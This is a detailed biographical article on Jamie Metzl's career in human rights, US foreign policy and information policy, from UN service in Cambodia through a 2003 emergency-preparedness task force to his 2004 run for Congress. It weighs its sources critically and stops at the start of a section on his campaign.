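# Jamie Metzl: from US foreign-policy official to technology futurist

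## Metzl's career in outline, his education and his work on Cambodia

Jamie Metzl (born 1968) is an American writer and speaker on genetics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. He spent most of the first two decades of his career on human rights, US foreign policy and Asia, first for the United Nations in Cambodia, then in the White House, the State Department and the Senate. In 2004 he ran for Congress in his home town of Kansas City, Missouri, and lost. His books include a study of Western policy towards Cambodia, several novels, and *Superconvergence* (2024), whose title is his term for genetics, biotechnology and AI advancing together and speeding one another up.

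The table lists his main posts. The titles mostly follow his Atlantic Council profile, *Jamie Metzl*, and the official biography on his website. The Council is a Washington think tank where he is a senior fellow.

| Years | Post | The body |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | Human rights officer | United Nations Transitional Authority in Cambodia (UNTAC), the mission that ran the country's transition to elections |
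| 1997–98 | White House Fellow | A US government programme that places people for a year as full-time assistants to senior officials |
| 1997–99 | Director for multilateral and humanitarian affairs | National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that advises the president on foreign and security policy and coordinates the departments |
| 1999–2001 | Senior coordinator for International Public Information, the system for coordinating what US agencies told foreign audiences | State Department, the US foreign ministry |
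| 2001–03 | Deputy staff director | Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees foreign policy and considers treaties and diplomatic nominations |
| 2003 | Project director, task force on emergency preparedness | Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank in New York |
| 2004 to about 2010 | Executive vice president | Asia Society, a New York non-profit that works on ties between Asia and the United States |
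| From about 2014 | Partner (he has since left) | Cranemere, an investment company |
| From 2019 | Member, expert committee on human genome editing (deliberate change to a person's DNA) | World Health Organization, the UN's health agency |
| From 2020 | Founder and chair | OneShared.World, a campaign for cooperation between countries |
| From 2025 | Commissioner | Lancet Commission on Precision Medicine, an expert panel due to report in 2028 |

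### How far to trust the biographies

Much of the published information about Metzl's early career comes from short biographies on the websites of institutions that hosted him, and these are less independent than they look. The Carnegie Endowment's *Jamie Metzl*, an undated profile from his time there as a visiting scholar, says he was at UNTAC from 1991 to 1993, where he "helped establish" a nationwide unit for investigating and monitoring human rights. *Jaime Metzl*, a profile from Partnership for Secure America, a bipartisan foreign-policy group he co-founded, has nearly the same sentence. So does an author's note at HuffPost, which adds that he speaks Khmer, Cambodia's main language. The likeliest explanation is that Metzl or his office supplied a single text, so the three count as one source.

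By his own account, Metzl's Wikipedia entry is no better as a check. In *Judgment at Wikipedia*, a wry, self-deprecating essay for Brown University's alumni magazine, Metzl (2010) recalled that he occasionally asked his assistant to add links to the page, a minor offence. He later found a notice at the top warning that a major contributor appeared to have a conflict of interest. The notice stemmed from a debate among editors over whether he was notable enough for an entry. One editor wanted him removed as "a minor individual in his purported field", while another defended him as a published scholar. Wikipedia had deleted an earlier version over copyright violations before someone rewrote it.

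The same essay describes Metzl as having "set up" the human rights unit in Cambodia, while the institutional profiles say he helped establish it. The profiles' wording is safer, because Metzl was 23 when the mission began and one junior officer is unlikely to have created a nationwide unit inside a large UN operation.

Outside documents, where they exist, confirm his degrees and job titles. The dates are less firmly established, and the evidence for how much he contributed to joint efforts is mostly his own account.

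### Brown, a Thai refugee camp and Oxford

Metzl earned his first degree at Brown University in Rhode Island. The alumni magazine gives his class year as 1990, which is good evidence for the degree and the date. His honours (magna cum laude and membership of Phi Beta Kappa) appear only in the biographies.

In 1988, aged 19, he volunteered at the Panat Nikhom refugee camp in Chonburi province, Thailand, where he taught Cambodian, Hmong and Vietnamese refugees and trained teachers. Panat Nikhom was mainly a processing centre, where refugees accepted by other countries waited and learned some of the language and customs of their new countries. This episode, too, rests on Metzl's account, but it fits what he did next. Almost everything he produced over the following eight years concerned Cambodia, and he later wrote about the region again in a novel, *The Depths of the Sea* (2004). It also fits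 the mood he remembered from his graduation. He wrote at the time that he had wanted to be "a hero of the world of light".

From Brown he went to Oxford for a doctorate in Southeast Asian history, which he completed in 1994. His subject was the failure of other countries to prevent the Cambodian genocide. Partway through, he took leave to work for the UN in Cambodia. The British Library's catalogue of doctoral theses records the doctorate, but only biographical accounts support the claim that he finished in a record two years of study.

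### The UN mission in Cambodia

The dates 1992 to 1993 fit his UN service; the usual dates, 1991 to 1993, cannot be quite right. UNTAC existed to carry out the Paris Agreements, the peace settlement for Cambodia (Heder, *Pol Pot at bay*), which the parties signed on 23 October 1991 (Gunn 2023, *Cambodia Watching Down Under*). The UN Security Council authorised the mission only in February 1992, and deployment began the next month. Cambodians voted in May 1993, and UNTAC's mandate ended that September.

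A small UN advance mission operated in Cambodia from late 1991. Metzl could have joined that first, or the biographies may count from the academic year in which he left Oxford, but there is no evidence for either. Richard Gough's 1996 review in Times Higher Education, *From rice fields to killing fields*, mentioned Metzl's "two-year United Nations experience in Cambodia", which fits two calendar years as well as two full years.

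Some online accounts now date his UN service to 2001 to 2003. That is impossible because the mission had closed eight years earlier, and Metzl had long since finished the doctorate he was supposedly on leave from. The mistake seems to be recent, since iiab.live's *Jamie Metzl*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry from May 2023, gives 1991 to 1993. The wrong years match those of his Senate job, so an editor may have confused the two jobs.

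The mission he joined was unusually ambitious. Cambodia's government, which Vietnam had installed in 1979, had been fighting three opposition factions, including the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement responsible for the mass killing of the 1970s. All four parties signed the Paris agreements. UNTAC was to disarm their forces, supervise the main ministries, bring refugees home from Thailand and hold an election. The agreements also gave it three human rights tasks: to teach people about their rights, to keep general watch over the authorities' conduct, and to investigate complaints and take corrective action where appropriate.

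A human rights officer took statements from people who reported killings, beatings or wrongful arrest, visited prisons, pressed local officials for answers and trained Cambodians to do the same work. One of the parties contesting the election controlled the police and courts across most of the country, so a voter whom the police had threatened could hardly complain to them, and someone from outside had to collect the reports. The unit for investigation and monitoring had to be national because the mission could tell a local feud from a campaign of intimidation only by comparing provinces. Metzl's biographies give his title and his part in founding the unit, but not his province, his cases or his rank.

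The unit's powers fell far short of its mandate. UNTAC could document an abuse and name the official behind it, but Cambodia had no independent courts to try him. The Khmer Rouge refused to disarm in mid-1992 and kept UN staff out of most of its territory.

Later writers have criticized what the mission left behind. Palladium's *The Forgotten UN Intervention to Build Democracy in Cambodia* (2021) quotes Sebastian Strangio, a journalist who spent years reporting from Phnom Penh. He describes reporters and human rights groups, both beneficiaries of the UN's intervention, producing great quantities of evidence of abuse while "little seemed to change". Overland's *Cambodia's curse*, a review of a book by the American journalist Joel Brinkley, relays a different criticism, that Western governments turned their backs on the country once the UN operation was over. Metzl was then writing a thesis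 about an earlier and far worse case of what Strangio describes, abuse that was known about but not acted on.

### *Western Responses to Human Rights Abuses in Cambodia, 1975-80*

Between April 1975 and January 1979 the Khmer Rouge under Pol Pot emptied Cambodia's cities, abolished money and killed or starved much of the population. Gough's review put the deaths at a million or more, a seventh of the population. *Statement on the Death of Pol Pot* (Clinton, 1998) used an estimate of two million. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove the regime from power within weeks, and civil war and famine followed.

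*Western Responses to Human Rights Abuses in Cambodia, 1975–80* (Metzl, 1996) traces how the responses of five groups changed: the Western public, academics and intellectuals, human rights organisations, governments and the United Nations. The 260-page book came out in a series linked to St Antony's College, Oxford, two years after Metzl's doctorate.

Western governments could not easily claim ignorance of the killing in the later part of the period. Refugees had been bringing accounts of it to Thailand since 1975, though some Western academics doubted them. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter called Cambodia's government the worst violator of human rights in the world. The UN Commission on Human Rights was by then gathering evidence, and the chairman of its expert sub-commission wrote an analysis of it for the commission's 1979 session. Up to this point Western governments had done little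 beyond condemning the regime.

Metzl's central argument is that the invasion forced Western states to choose between the rights of individual Cambodians and their own strategic interests. Accepting the government Vietnam installed would have helped to keep the Khmer Rouge out, but Vietnam was a Soviet ally, so it would also have rewarded Moscow's side in the Cold War. The West chose its strategic interests, and Metzl sees that choice in its policies on the refugees and the famine as well as in its votes at the United Nations. He also argues that the choice laid the ground for the thirteen years of civil war that followed the invasion and ended with the Paris Agreements. By his account, UNTAC therefore went to Cambodia to deal with the aftermath of a war that Western policy had helped to prolong.

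The diplomatic record gives him a good deal of support. When the sub-commission chairman's analysis came up in 1979, the Commission on Human Rights postponed it on the ground that the Khmer Rouge had fallen, and from then on it discussed only the Vietnamese occupation. Metzl wrote a separate article about the commission, *The U.N. Commission on Human Rights and Cambodia, 1975-1980* (1996). Britain formally recognized the Khmer Rouge government until December 1979, eleven months after it had lost the capital, and the ousted regime kept Cambodia's UN seat. In July 1981 an international conference in New York issued a fifteen-point declaration on Cambodia that mentioned human rights only once, at the end of a paragraph on the country's right to be free from outside aggression.

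Gough, a writer of books on Southeast Asia, found the study "very readable" and accepted without objection its thesis that national interest had pushed human rights off the agenda. But most of his review covers Ben Kiernan's *The Pol Pot Regime*, and his few lines on Metzl show that he liked the study more than they test its argument. An essay on Crimes of War, a website about the laws of war, reaches much the same conclusion, that most states expressed horror and did nothing, and that Western policy after 1979 made things worse.

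The argument explains Western conduct after the killing much better than inaction during it, because the choice it describes arose in December 1978, when most of the Khmer Rouge's victims were already dead. There is a simpler explanation for the earlier years. The United States had just lost a war in the region, and the Khmer Rouge had cut nearly all the trade and aid ties that outsiders might have used as leverage.

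Countries also opposed Vietnam for reasons beyond self-interest. Cambodia's neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations saw the invasion as a breach of sovereignty, which small states have good reason to defend even when the government overthrown is monstrous. Britain was less passive before the invasion than the word "failure" suggests, because public pressure pushed ministers to act as the reports grew worse. None of this justifies the policy from 1979 onward, where Metzl's case is strongest.

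### Harvard and the White House Fellowship

Metzl then graduated from Harvard Law School in 1997. While there, he began publishing on whether outsiders could have used broadcasting to hinder the genocide in Rwanda. This idea shaped his first government work.

Metzl's entry into government is better documented than anything before it. The American Forces Press Service's *Three Officers Named White House Fellows*, a notice from 1997, lists "Jamie Frederic Metzl, 28, Cambridge, Mass." among fifteen people whom President Bill Clinton had chosen from hundreds of applicants. The age matches his birth in July 1968, and Cambridge is home to Harvard. The notice dates the appointments to 25 June, while the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential papers, gives the same total of fifteen but dates them to 24 June. Fellows worked for a year as full-time assistants to cabinet secretaries,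 agency heads or senior White House staff. Metzl's biographies place him at the National Security Council from 1997, so the fellowship probably first took him there.

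## Information intervention: his proposal and his government work on it

After examining governments' failures in Cambodia, Metzl considered, while finishing his law degree, how they could respond to mass killing when they were unwilling to send troops. His article *Information Intervention: When Switching Channels Isn't Enough*, in the November/December 1997 issue of Foreign Affairs, proposed what he called information intervention, in which outsiders act against broadcasts that incite mass violence. They could monitor the broadcasts, answer them with their own programmes, or jam them by transmitting on the same frequency so that listeners could not make out the original.

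Metzl wanted the UN to have a permanent unit for this work. Price (2000) summarises the unit's tasks in *Information Intervention*, a legal study of media policy in Bosnia. The unit would first monitor local radio and television in places where violence seemed likely, to give early warning, and then air "peace broadcasting" to counter the incitement. Metzl reserved jamming for extreme cases, and under his scheme the Security Council would authorise intervention case by case, as Zehle (2004) notes in *Interventionist Media in Times of Crisis*.

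Much of the appeal of information intervention was that it would demand little of governments. Metzl complained that states had to choose between "massive, armed humanitarian intervention and mere symbolic action". After American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, Washington was reluctant to intervene militarily, and he feared that governments would reject information measures along with military ones.

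### Rwanda and the legal case for jamming

His main example was Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded in 1993. Its backers included the president's financial adviser and the transport minister. RTLM was informal and funny, and used some material from listeners, so even soldiers in the mainly Tutsi rebel army tuned in. It broadcast around the clock for the first ten days of the genocide of the Tutsi minority, which began after the president died in a plane crash on 6 April 1994. The station aired lists of people to hunt down. In one broadcast, which the columnist Jim Mann quoted in *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal* (Los Angeles Times, 1997), RTLM told listeners to take up "spears, clubs, guns, swords, stones".

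Metzl's *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997), a longer article for lawyers, describes two cases that show how much power RTLM had over individual lives. A journalist whom the station had named phoned repeatedly to beg for a retraction, got one and survived. A captured car mechanic was freed after the station called for his release.

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, was among the first to suggest jamming. The US Committee for Refugees, a Washington advocacy group, called for it on 3 May, adding that American military personnel had told it they could start almost immediately. Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the secretary of state on 1 June. The US Air Force had six aircraft, known as Commando Solo, that could block a station and broadcast in its place, but it never sent one.

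The official American reason for not jamming was that it would break international law. Metzl interviewed State and Defense Department officials in late 1996 and concluded that the law was a small but real part of the explanation, and that practical reluctance mattered more. Telecommunications treaties forbid a state to cause "harmful interference" to another country's stations, because signals cross borders and every country's broadcasting depends on the others' restraint. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also protects the freedom to receive information from abroad. The United States had strong reasons to defend both principles after 1948, when the Soviet Union began jamming American and British radio. By 1949 the Soviets were operating about a thousand jamming stations.

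Metzl replied that this strict reading belonged to the Cold War. The Universal Declaration allows limits on rights. The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit incitement to racial violence. Even American law, which protects speech unusually strongly, does not protect speech intended to provoke imminent lawless action and likely to succeed. As for sovereignty, the Security Council had already authorised interventions in Somalia in 1992 and Haiti in 1994.

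This argument is very strong when applied to RTLM in April 1994, since no serious theory of free expression protects reading out the names of people to be killed. It is a weaker basis for a permanent unit, because most inflammatory stations are less explicit and someone would have to decide which ones justified intervention.

### Who decides, and would it have worked?

Mann's column attacked Metzl's proposal, mainly by asking who would choose the programmes to block and what would keep politics out of the choice. Richard Richter, director of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded station that broadcasts into repressive Asian countries, told Mann that China would ask the UN to jam American programmes.

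Metzl's plan partly answers Richter's objection, because the United States would veto any Security Council attempt to jam an American station. But a permanent member could also use its veto to protect a guilty station whose government is an ally. France had been close to Rwanda's government. Activists asked French forces to jam RTLM in 1994, and a French official later said the forces had been unable to find the transmitter. Human Rights Watch rejected that explanation.

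Another danger, which Metzl conceded in a footnote, was that legal recognition of a right to jam in some circumstances would make it easier for individual states to jam on their own judgement. He hoped that agreed norms would let other countries condemn abuses, but this would be a weak safeguard against a government that already censors its own press. Mann thought the whole approach mistaken. Metzl had written that after the Cold War "a more nuanced view should be possible", and Mann replied that the free flow of information had been one of the aims of the Cold War, not merely a means of winning it.

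Metzl also claimed that jamming RTLM and substituting messages of peace would have had "a significant impact on the course of events". Article 19, a free-expression group, agreed that someone should have stopped the broadcasts once the genocide began. But according to Zehle, it held that the killing would have gone on without them. The organisers had militias and state networks, and had planned the operation carefully. Linda Kirschke, who wrote one of the group's studies, added that dwelling on hate radio helps foreign governments cover up their failure to heed earlier warnings. After the rebels took the capital, RTLM switched to mobile transmitters, which would have been hard to jam without people on the ground.

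Jamming RTLM would probably have saved some of the people it identified by name or location, but the evidence does not support a much larger effect. The refugee committee's appeal came almost four weeks into the genocide, so even a prompt response would have been too late for a great many victims.

### The seizure of transmitters in Bosnia

The closest thing to a trial of Metzl's idea took place in Bosnia as his article was appearing, though nothing suggests he prompted it. NATO troops were enforcing the Dayton Accords, the 1995 peace settlement, while an international official, the High Representative, oversaw their civilian provisions. Their most stubborn opponent among broadcasters was SRT Pale, a television station controlled by allies of Radovan Karadzic, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader.

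In August 1997 SRT Pale compared NATO's soldiers to Nazis. In September it introduced a press conference by the chief prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal with a commentary calling the tribunal a political instrument. The station broadcast an apology on 30 September. NATO troops seized its transmitters the next day anyway and kept control of them until April 1998.

Price shows how hard it was to keep SRT Pale off the air. By 16 October the station was broadcasting again from military vehicles fitted with the equipment. NATO jammed it with a Commando Solo aircraft and later supplied the area with a rival Serb station by satellite. Karadzic's allies then opened another broadcasting centre in Foca.

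Price is more troubled by the legal side. A declaration by the governments supervising the peace had allowed the High Representative to suspend any media in "persistent and blatant contravention" of the spirit or letter of the accords. That wording covers far more than incitement to violence, and officials kept changing their explanations of what it covered. SRT Pale had no formal hearing and no right of review. The seizure was also part of an election contest between two Serb factions, one of which the West was backing. Price concludes that each time outsiders close a station they dislike, information intervention becomes harder to distinguish from censorship.

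Bosnia was also an easy case legally because the parties to the accords had consented to the international presence, whereas Metzl's unit would often have had to work without consent. Price proposes clear published rules and a body to apply them, which he found missing from the literature on information intervention, including Metzl's proposal. The UN never created the unit, but the term caught on among specialists. *Forging Peace*, a later collection on media and conflict, has a chapter in which Metzl defines the term in an interview.

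### From the White House to the State Department

By the time the Foreign Affairs article came out, Metzl was in government. His White House fellowship lasted only a year, but his biographies list him at the National Security Council (NSC) until 1999. He probably stayed on as a regular staff member, because his name is still on an NSC routing list dated 28 September 1998, when the fellowship year should have been over (Clinton Library, 1998).

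In *Ready, Aim, Inform*, a critical article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times*, Bleifuss (2000) describes Metzl as a recent aide to Richard Clarke, the NSC's counter-terrorism chief. Metzl's biographies leave out this role, which he may have combined with his post as a director. He later traced his interest in genetics to these years.

He had moved to the State Department by 21 April 1999, when he was sending email from an address there. Besides senior coordinator for International Public Information (IPI), his titles there included senior adviser to the under secretary for public diplomacy and senior adviser for information technology, according to the author's note on a newspaper column by Metzl (2001). Government papers give the most detail about his work as coordinator.

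### Presidential Decision Directive 68

President Clinton set up the IPI system on 30 April 1999 through the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-68* (1999), usually called PDD-68. The system was meant to improve what the US government told foreign audiences, both to prevent or limit crises and to win support for American policy. The directive's premise, that Bosnia and Rwanda had shown "the unfortunate power of inaccurate and malicious information", closely resembles the thinking in Metzl's articles.

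The directive created a core group of officials at assistant-secretary level from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the foreign aid agency, the US Information Agency (USIA) and other bodies. From 1 October 1999, when the State Department absorbed most of USIA, the under secretary for public diplomacy or a delegate would chair it. The group had ten months to produce a national strategy, with plans for particular crises. Each plan was to cover the threshold for American involvement, the resources and tools required, the length of the effort and its intended result. Officials had to fit these plans into the government's wider planning for the same crises, so that information work would not be an afterthought.

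PDD-68 covers open, accurate information and support for independent media but does not mention jamming, which makes it a national version of the milder parts of Metzl's proposal. It also aims to advance American interests, a promotional purpose that a UN unit would not have had.

The directive may also be too optimistic about outside media. It praises American networks for helping to make Bosnia's Open Broadcast Network "a success", but Price found that in 1997 few people were watching the network and neither the Bosnians nor the donors were happy, though by late 1998 its signal reached about half the population.

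Accounts of the directive's origins differ. Bleifuss says it came about because officials discovered during the 1999 Kosovo war that nobody was coordinating the case for American policy abroad. Brough (2001), in *Assessing the Potential of PDD-68*, a paper for the US Army War College, also cites the 1994 operation in Haiti as an origin. The Kosovo war may have sped up work on the policy, but that work had already begun. The Clinton Library file on the policy contains a cable about the public response to possible strikes on Iraq, dated December 1998, three months before the Kosovo bombing started.

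Bleifuss also states that Metzl wrote the draft charter for the new system. This is plausible because the premise closely follows Metzl's articles, but no second source confirms it, and Bleifuss gets Metzl's age wrong, giving it as 37 when he was 31.

### Broadcasting into Serbia

NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which Serbia dominated, from March to June 1999 to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. *Kosovo Conflict*, a study of public diplomacy in the war, quotes a scholar who called the accompanying broadcasts and psychological operations "the most concentrated media focus directed toward a single foreign country" in American history.

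One part of this was Ring Around Serbia, a chain of FM transmitters in neighbouring countries. They carried Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and other foreign stations to Serbs, whose government had taken over B-92, an independent radio station in Belgrade. Cables in the Clinton Library's *Ring Around Serbia* (1999) file describe the arrangement in Croatia. The Croatian government offered a 200-metre tower at Belje, within range of Belgrade. The Americans were to supply about $80,000 of equipment and pay the running costs, and Croatian state television was to install and maintain the equipment. This resembled the "peace broadcasting" in Metzl's 1997 article, except that the broadcaster was now a party to the war.

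*2 items* (Naplan and Metzl, 1999), an email exchange that the Clinton Library has released with related papers, shows Metzl's own part most clearly. On 21 April Steven Naplan of the NSC staff asked for news of the ring and of coordination with NATO allies. Later that day Metzl replied that the BBC, Radio France Internationale and Deutsche Welle had agreed to provide programmes. He also asked for a meeting with the allies in Brussels, which he wanted to attend. Two days later he listed five sub-groups that reported to the IPI working group, including one on countering Serbian propaganda. In June he wrote up a meeting about two more transmitters, one to reach Serbia from Kosovo and the other for broadcasts in Albanian.

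Metzl's work, as recorded in these papers, matches his title of coordinator. He gathered information from several agencies, reported to the White House and recorded who had agreed to do what. Others placed the equipment and negotiated with host governments. Nothing in the files shows that the ring was his idea, or how many Serbs listened to it.

Yugoslavia soon challenged the broadcasts under the law that had featured in the Rwandan debate. In September 1999 it complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, that the signal from Belje was causing harmful interference to Radio Belgrade. A Croatian official suspected the Serbs had started a new station to create the problem. In Romania, according to another cable, Belgrade blocked the American signal by letting a local broadcaster use the same frequency.

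The most awkward complaint came from Bosnia, where the High Representative had by then created the kind of media regulator that Price wanted. In October the regulator found that a Bosnian Serb station with an American transmitter was breaking its licence by broadcasting into Yugoslavia. The US embassy marked its report for the attention of "Rubin/Metzl", meaning Metzl and James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman. Five years earlier Washington had cited the rules on interference as its reason for leaving RTLM alone, and others were now applying those rules to its own broadcasts.

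### The dispute of 1999

In July 1999 the Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, obtained the draft IPI charter. An unnamed former official told its reporter Ben Barber that the system was really aimed at "spinning the American public". In Barber's follow-up, *White House says information system not aimed at U.S.* (1999), White House spokesman David Leavy called the charge "totally inaccurate". Leavy said that the officers who dealt with American reporters were entirely separate from those who supported policy overseas.

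Gene Kopp, a former deputy head of USIA, was unconvinced. He argued that with most of USIA moving into the State Department, it would be very difficult to keep the two kinds of work apart, and the temptation to use the system for party advantage would be "probably irresistible". *Spinning the World* (1999), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, explained how foreign messages could reach Americans without anyone planning it. US news organisations repeat foreign reports, so a story that Washington had planted abroad could appear in the US as independent news. By August, copies of Barber's article were circulating on internet mailing lists.

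PDD-68 itself supports the White House's position, since it restricts IPI to "foreign audiences only". The draft charter is less reassuring because, according to Bleifuss, it recommended that information for American audiences be "coordinated, integrated, deconflicted and synchronized" with the core group. One of the five sub-groups on Metzl's April list was for outreach to Serb-Americans "as conduit to Serbia".

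Kopp and Cato were right that the separation Leavy described could not be maintained in practice, whatever officials intended. But none of this is evidence of a domestic propaganda campaign. The most serious allegation rested on an anonymous source, and governments can coordinate simply to avoid contradicting themselves.

Bleifuss made a better criticism, based on an article Metzl had published in The Washington Quarterly that summer. Metzl treated the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in August 1998 as sound policy that the government had presented badly. But the New York Times reported in October 1999 that senior officials had argued strenuously beforehand over whether to attack any target in Sudan, and that State Department analysts had begun drafting a report that found the bombing unjustified. If the analysts were right, better presentation would only have helped the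 government win support for a mistake.

### The call to revive the system

Two years later, IPI was still more a plan than a working system. In April 2001, Brough was urging the new Bush administration to fully implement PDD-68. Metzl had left the State Department by then, and he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment at the time of the 11 September attacks.

In *U.S. Must Win Battle of Images*, a Baltimore Sun column published three weeks after the attacks, Metzl (2001) called on the administration to convene the directive's coordinating body "immediately". He wanted many more American broadcasts to the Middle East, support for moderate Arab news organisations and close monitoring of local stations, some of which he said were inciting violence. He did not propose jamming stations, but he recommended using the "full force of American diplomatic power" where a state controlled a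 hostile one.

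## Senate staff, the 2004 run for Congress and the policy institutes

When his Baltimore Sun column appeared on 3 October 2001, Metzl was still at the Carnegie Endowment and held an international affairs fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither was a Senate job, so if his biographies are right that he joined the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2001, he must have done so in the last three months of the year. Roll Call's *Cleaver Seen as Likely Candidate*, published in early 2004, also gives the dates as 2001 to 2003 and places him under Senator Joe Biden, the committee's chairman.

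By March 2003 he had left and was running a project at the Council on Foreign Relations, so he spent at most about a year and a half on the committee. Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, became its Democratic staff director only in 2002, according to the State Department's *Biographies of the Secretaries of State*. Metzl was therefore Blinken's deputy for part of his time there and probably started under Blinken's predecessor.

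Each party on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has its own staff. The chairman picks the majority's staff director, as Senator Bob Menendez later did. A deputy stands in when the director is away and helps divide work among the regional specialists, prepare senators for hearings, keep track of treaties and nominations, and negotiate wording with the other party's staff. Deputies can influence the committee's work but cannot vote, and little of what they do is publicly recorded. During Metzl's time the committee dealt with the war in Afghanistan and held hearings on Iraq, but it is not clear which of these he handled.

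Roll Call reported that he also organised foreign-policy seminars for Senator Jean Carnahan of Missouri during her 2002 race and sat in her "legal war room" on election day. Carnahan lost by about one percentage point. Her defeat helped Republicans retake the Senate, so Biden lost the chairmanship in January 2003.

### The 2003 task force on emergency responders

Early in 2003 Leslie Gelb, the Council's president, asked Metzl to direct a task force on whether police, firefighters, hospitals and other emergency services could cope with another large terrorist attack. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, chaired it, and Richard Clarke was senior adviser. In his acknowledgements Metzl described Clarke as a friend and mentor who had been his boss at the NSC six years earlier, which supports Bleifuss's description of Metzl as Clarke's aide. The subject was new to Metzl, but he knew the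 approach from PDD-68, which had required officials to plan their information work before a crisis. The task force wanted the same advance planning for fire engines and hospital beds.

The task force's twenty members included a former secretary of state, a former head of both the CIA and the FBI, three Nobel laureates and the commissioners of professional basketball and American football. Rudman, Clarke and Metzl (2003) explain in *Drastically Underfunded, Dangerously Unprepared* that the figures came from professional associations for each service, which estimated what their members lacked. Two budget research groups, the Concord Coalition and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, then helped to analyse the estimates. The team also visited Baltimore, San Francisco and Kansas City.

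The analysts counted one-off purchases once and annual costs five times, to cover the five years from 2004. Where an association gave no figure for upkeep, the analysts assumed 30% of the purchase price in each of the four later years. They then subtracted the planned federal grants, plus a further 30% they expected states to add.

| Additional need, 2004–08 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fire services: equipment and training for chemical, biological and similar incidents | 36.8 |
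| Hospitals: protective gear, decontamination, communications, staff | 29.6 |
| Search and rescue in collapsed buildings | 15.2 |
| Emergency telephone (911) systems | 10.4 |
| Radios that work across different services | 6.8 |
| Public health laboratories, staff and disease tracking | 6.7 |
| Command centres, animal disease, ambulance systems, planning and exercises | 8.1 |
| **Total** | **113.6** |
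| Less general federal grants and the expected state share | −15.2 |
| **Funding gap** | **98.4** |

Federal spending was about $5.4 billion a year. The federal government would have had to raise that to $25.1 billion to close the gap on its own. State and local spending was so poorly recorded that the task force could only estimate it at between $26 billion and $76 billion over the five years.

The $98.4 billion estimate drew on figures from associations, which have an interest in a high estimate of their own needs, but the task force cut some of those figures sharply. In *Testimony of Jamie Metzl Before the House Select Committee on Homeland Security*, given on 17 July, Metzl (2003) said that the fire services' high estimate had been about $85 billion. For radios, the analysts rejected an $18 billion estimate and multiplied the cost of a pilot project around Washington by 200, the number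 of regions.

Even so, the largest item is based on a guess. The fire association had said that its estimate for equipment and training could fall by two-thirds if trained firefighters already had basic equipment. The task force thought this unrealistic and cut the estimate by one-third instead. A two-thirds cut would have lowered the total by at least another $11 billion.

But the total also left out large costs. It included nothing for the police, because police organisations could not produce a reliable estimate, and it excluded overtime pay for training and the cost of responding to a nuclear attack or a major epidemic. The task force called its estimate very preliminary, and the true figure could have been well above or below $98.4 billion.

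The task force's more durable finding was that nobody had defined what "prepared" meant. There was no national standard for how many people a city of a given size should be able to decontaminate or vaccinate, for example, so nobody could measure how far a city fell short. Federal money was also not distributed according to risk. Because the federal formula guaranteed every state a minimum, Wyoming received $10.00 per resident from the Department of Homeland Security, while New York State received $1.40. The task force asked Congress to require national standards, provide funding for several years at a time and send more money to the places most at risk.

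### The government's reply

The department's spokesman, Gordon Johndroe, told the Associated Press that the figure was "grossly inflated" and that officials were already carrying out some of the other recommendations. Washington Technology's *First responders lack funds to handle catastrophic attacks* (2003) also reports his statement that the department had given out more grant money than ever before and was distributing it according to threats, not by the formulas used before September 2001. The payments to Wyoming and New York are hard to reconcile with his claim that threats determined the distribution.

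Clarke (2003), in *Testimony of Richard A. Clarke*, told a Senate subcommittee in September about two further responses. One spokesman had accused the task force of wanting "gold plated telephones", and another had said, "You could spend the whole gross national product on first responders." The task force had made almost the same remark in its own report, as an argument for setting standards first. Clarke wanted Congress to require something like the Pentagon's budget process because otherwise, he said, the debate would always sink to "my number is better than your number". In the Pentagon's process, planners assess threats, work out the forces needed to meet them and set out what each level of spending would buy over five years.

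Clarke made the stronger case in this exchange. The department could reasonably doubt the total, but in these replies it gave no estimate of its own and did not say which items were too high.

### An open seat in Kansas City

In the summer of 2003 Metzl moved back to Kansas City to run for Congress in Missouri's Fifth District. He was initially challenging the incumbent, Karen McCarthy, a fellow Democrat in her fifth term who had been struggling with staff departures and alcohol problems. The district had elected Democrats since 1948, so the winner of the Democratic primary could expect to win the seat. On 21 December McCarthy announced that she would retire.

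This helped Metzl only briefly, because Emanuel Cleaver entered the race in early February. Cleaver had been Kansas City's first African American mayor, from 1991 to 1999, and the city had named a street after him. He was also pastor of a church with more than 2,000 members. Black residents made up about a quarter of the district, but local observers expected them to cast a third of the primary vote. William Lacy Clay, a congressman from St Louis, had urged Cleaver to run, and the Congressional Black Caucus helped pay for his campaign.

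Cleaver's known weakness was with white voters in the more suburban parts of the city, a majority of whom had not backed him even when he was elected mayor. Democratic strategists told Roll Call that Metzl would have to win nearly all the white vote while limiting his losses among Black voters. Metzl's campaign also hoped that Republicans and independents would vote in the Democratic primary, as Missouri allowed.

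Metzl was 35 and had never run for office. Damian Thorman, another early candidate, said Metzl had never voted in a primary and questioned his decision to return to the district to run. Metzl answered that his work in Washington was the experience the district needed.

His early start did help him raise money. Roll Call's *Metzl Makes It a Race in Missouri* reported that he had raised $576,000 by the end of March, while Cleaver had raised $280,000 in his first quarter of active fundraising. Just before the vote, Roll Call's *Missouri Votes to Tap Two for House* reported totals of $905,000 for Metzl and $589,000 for Cleaver. Metzl spent nearly all of his. ProPublica's *Friends Of Jamie Metzl*, a list of the campaign's financial filings, shows that the campaign had $458,370 at the end of June and $2,973 at the end of September.

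### Policy papers and a car wash

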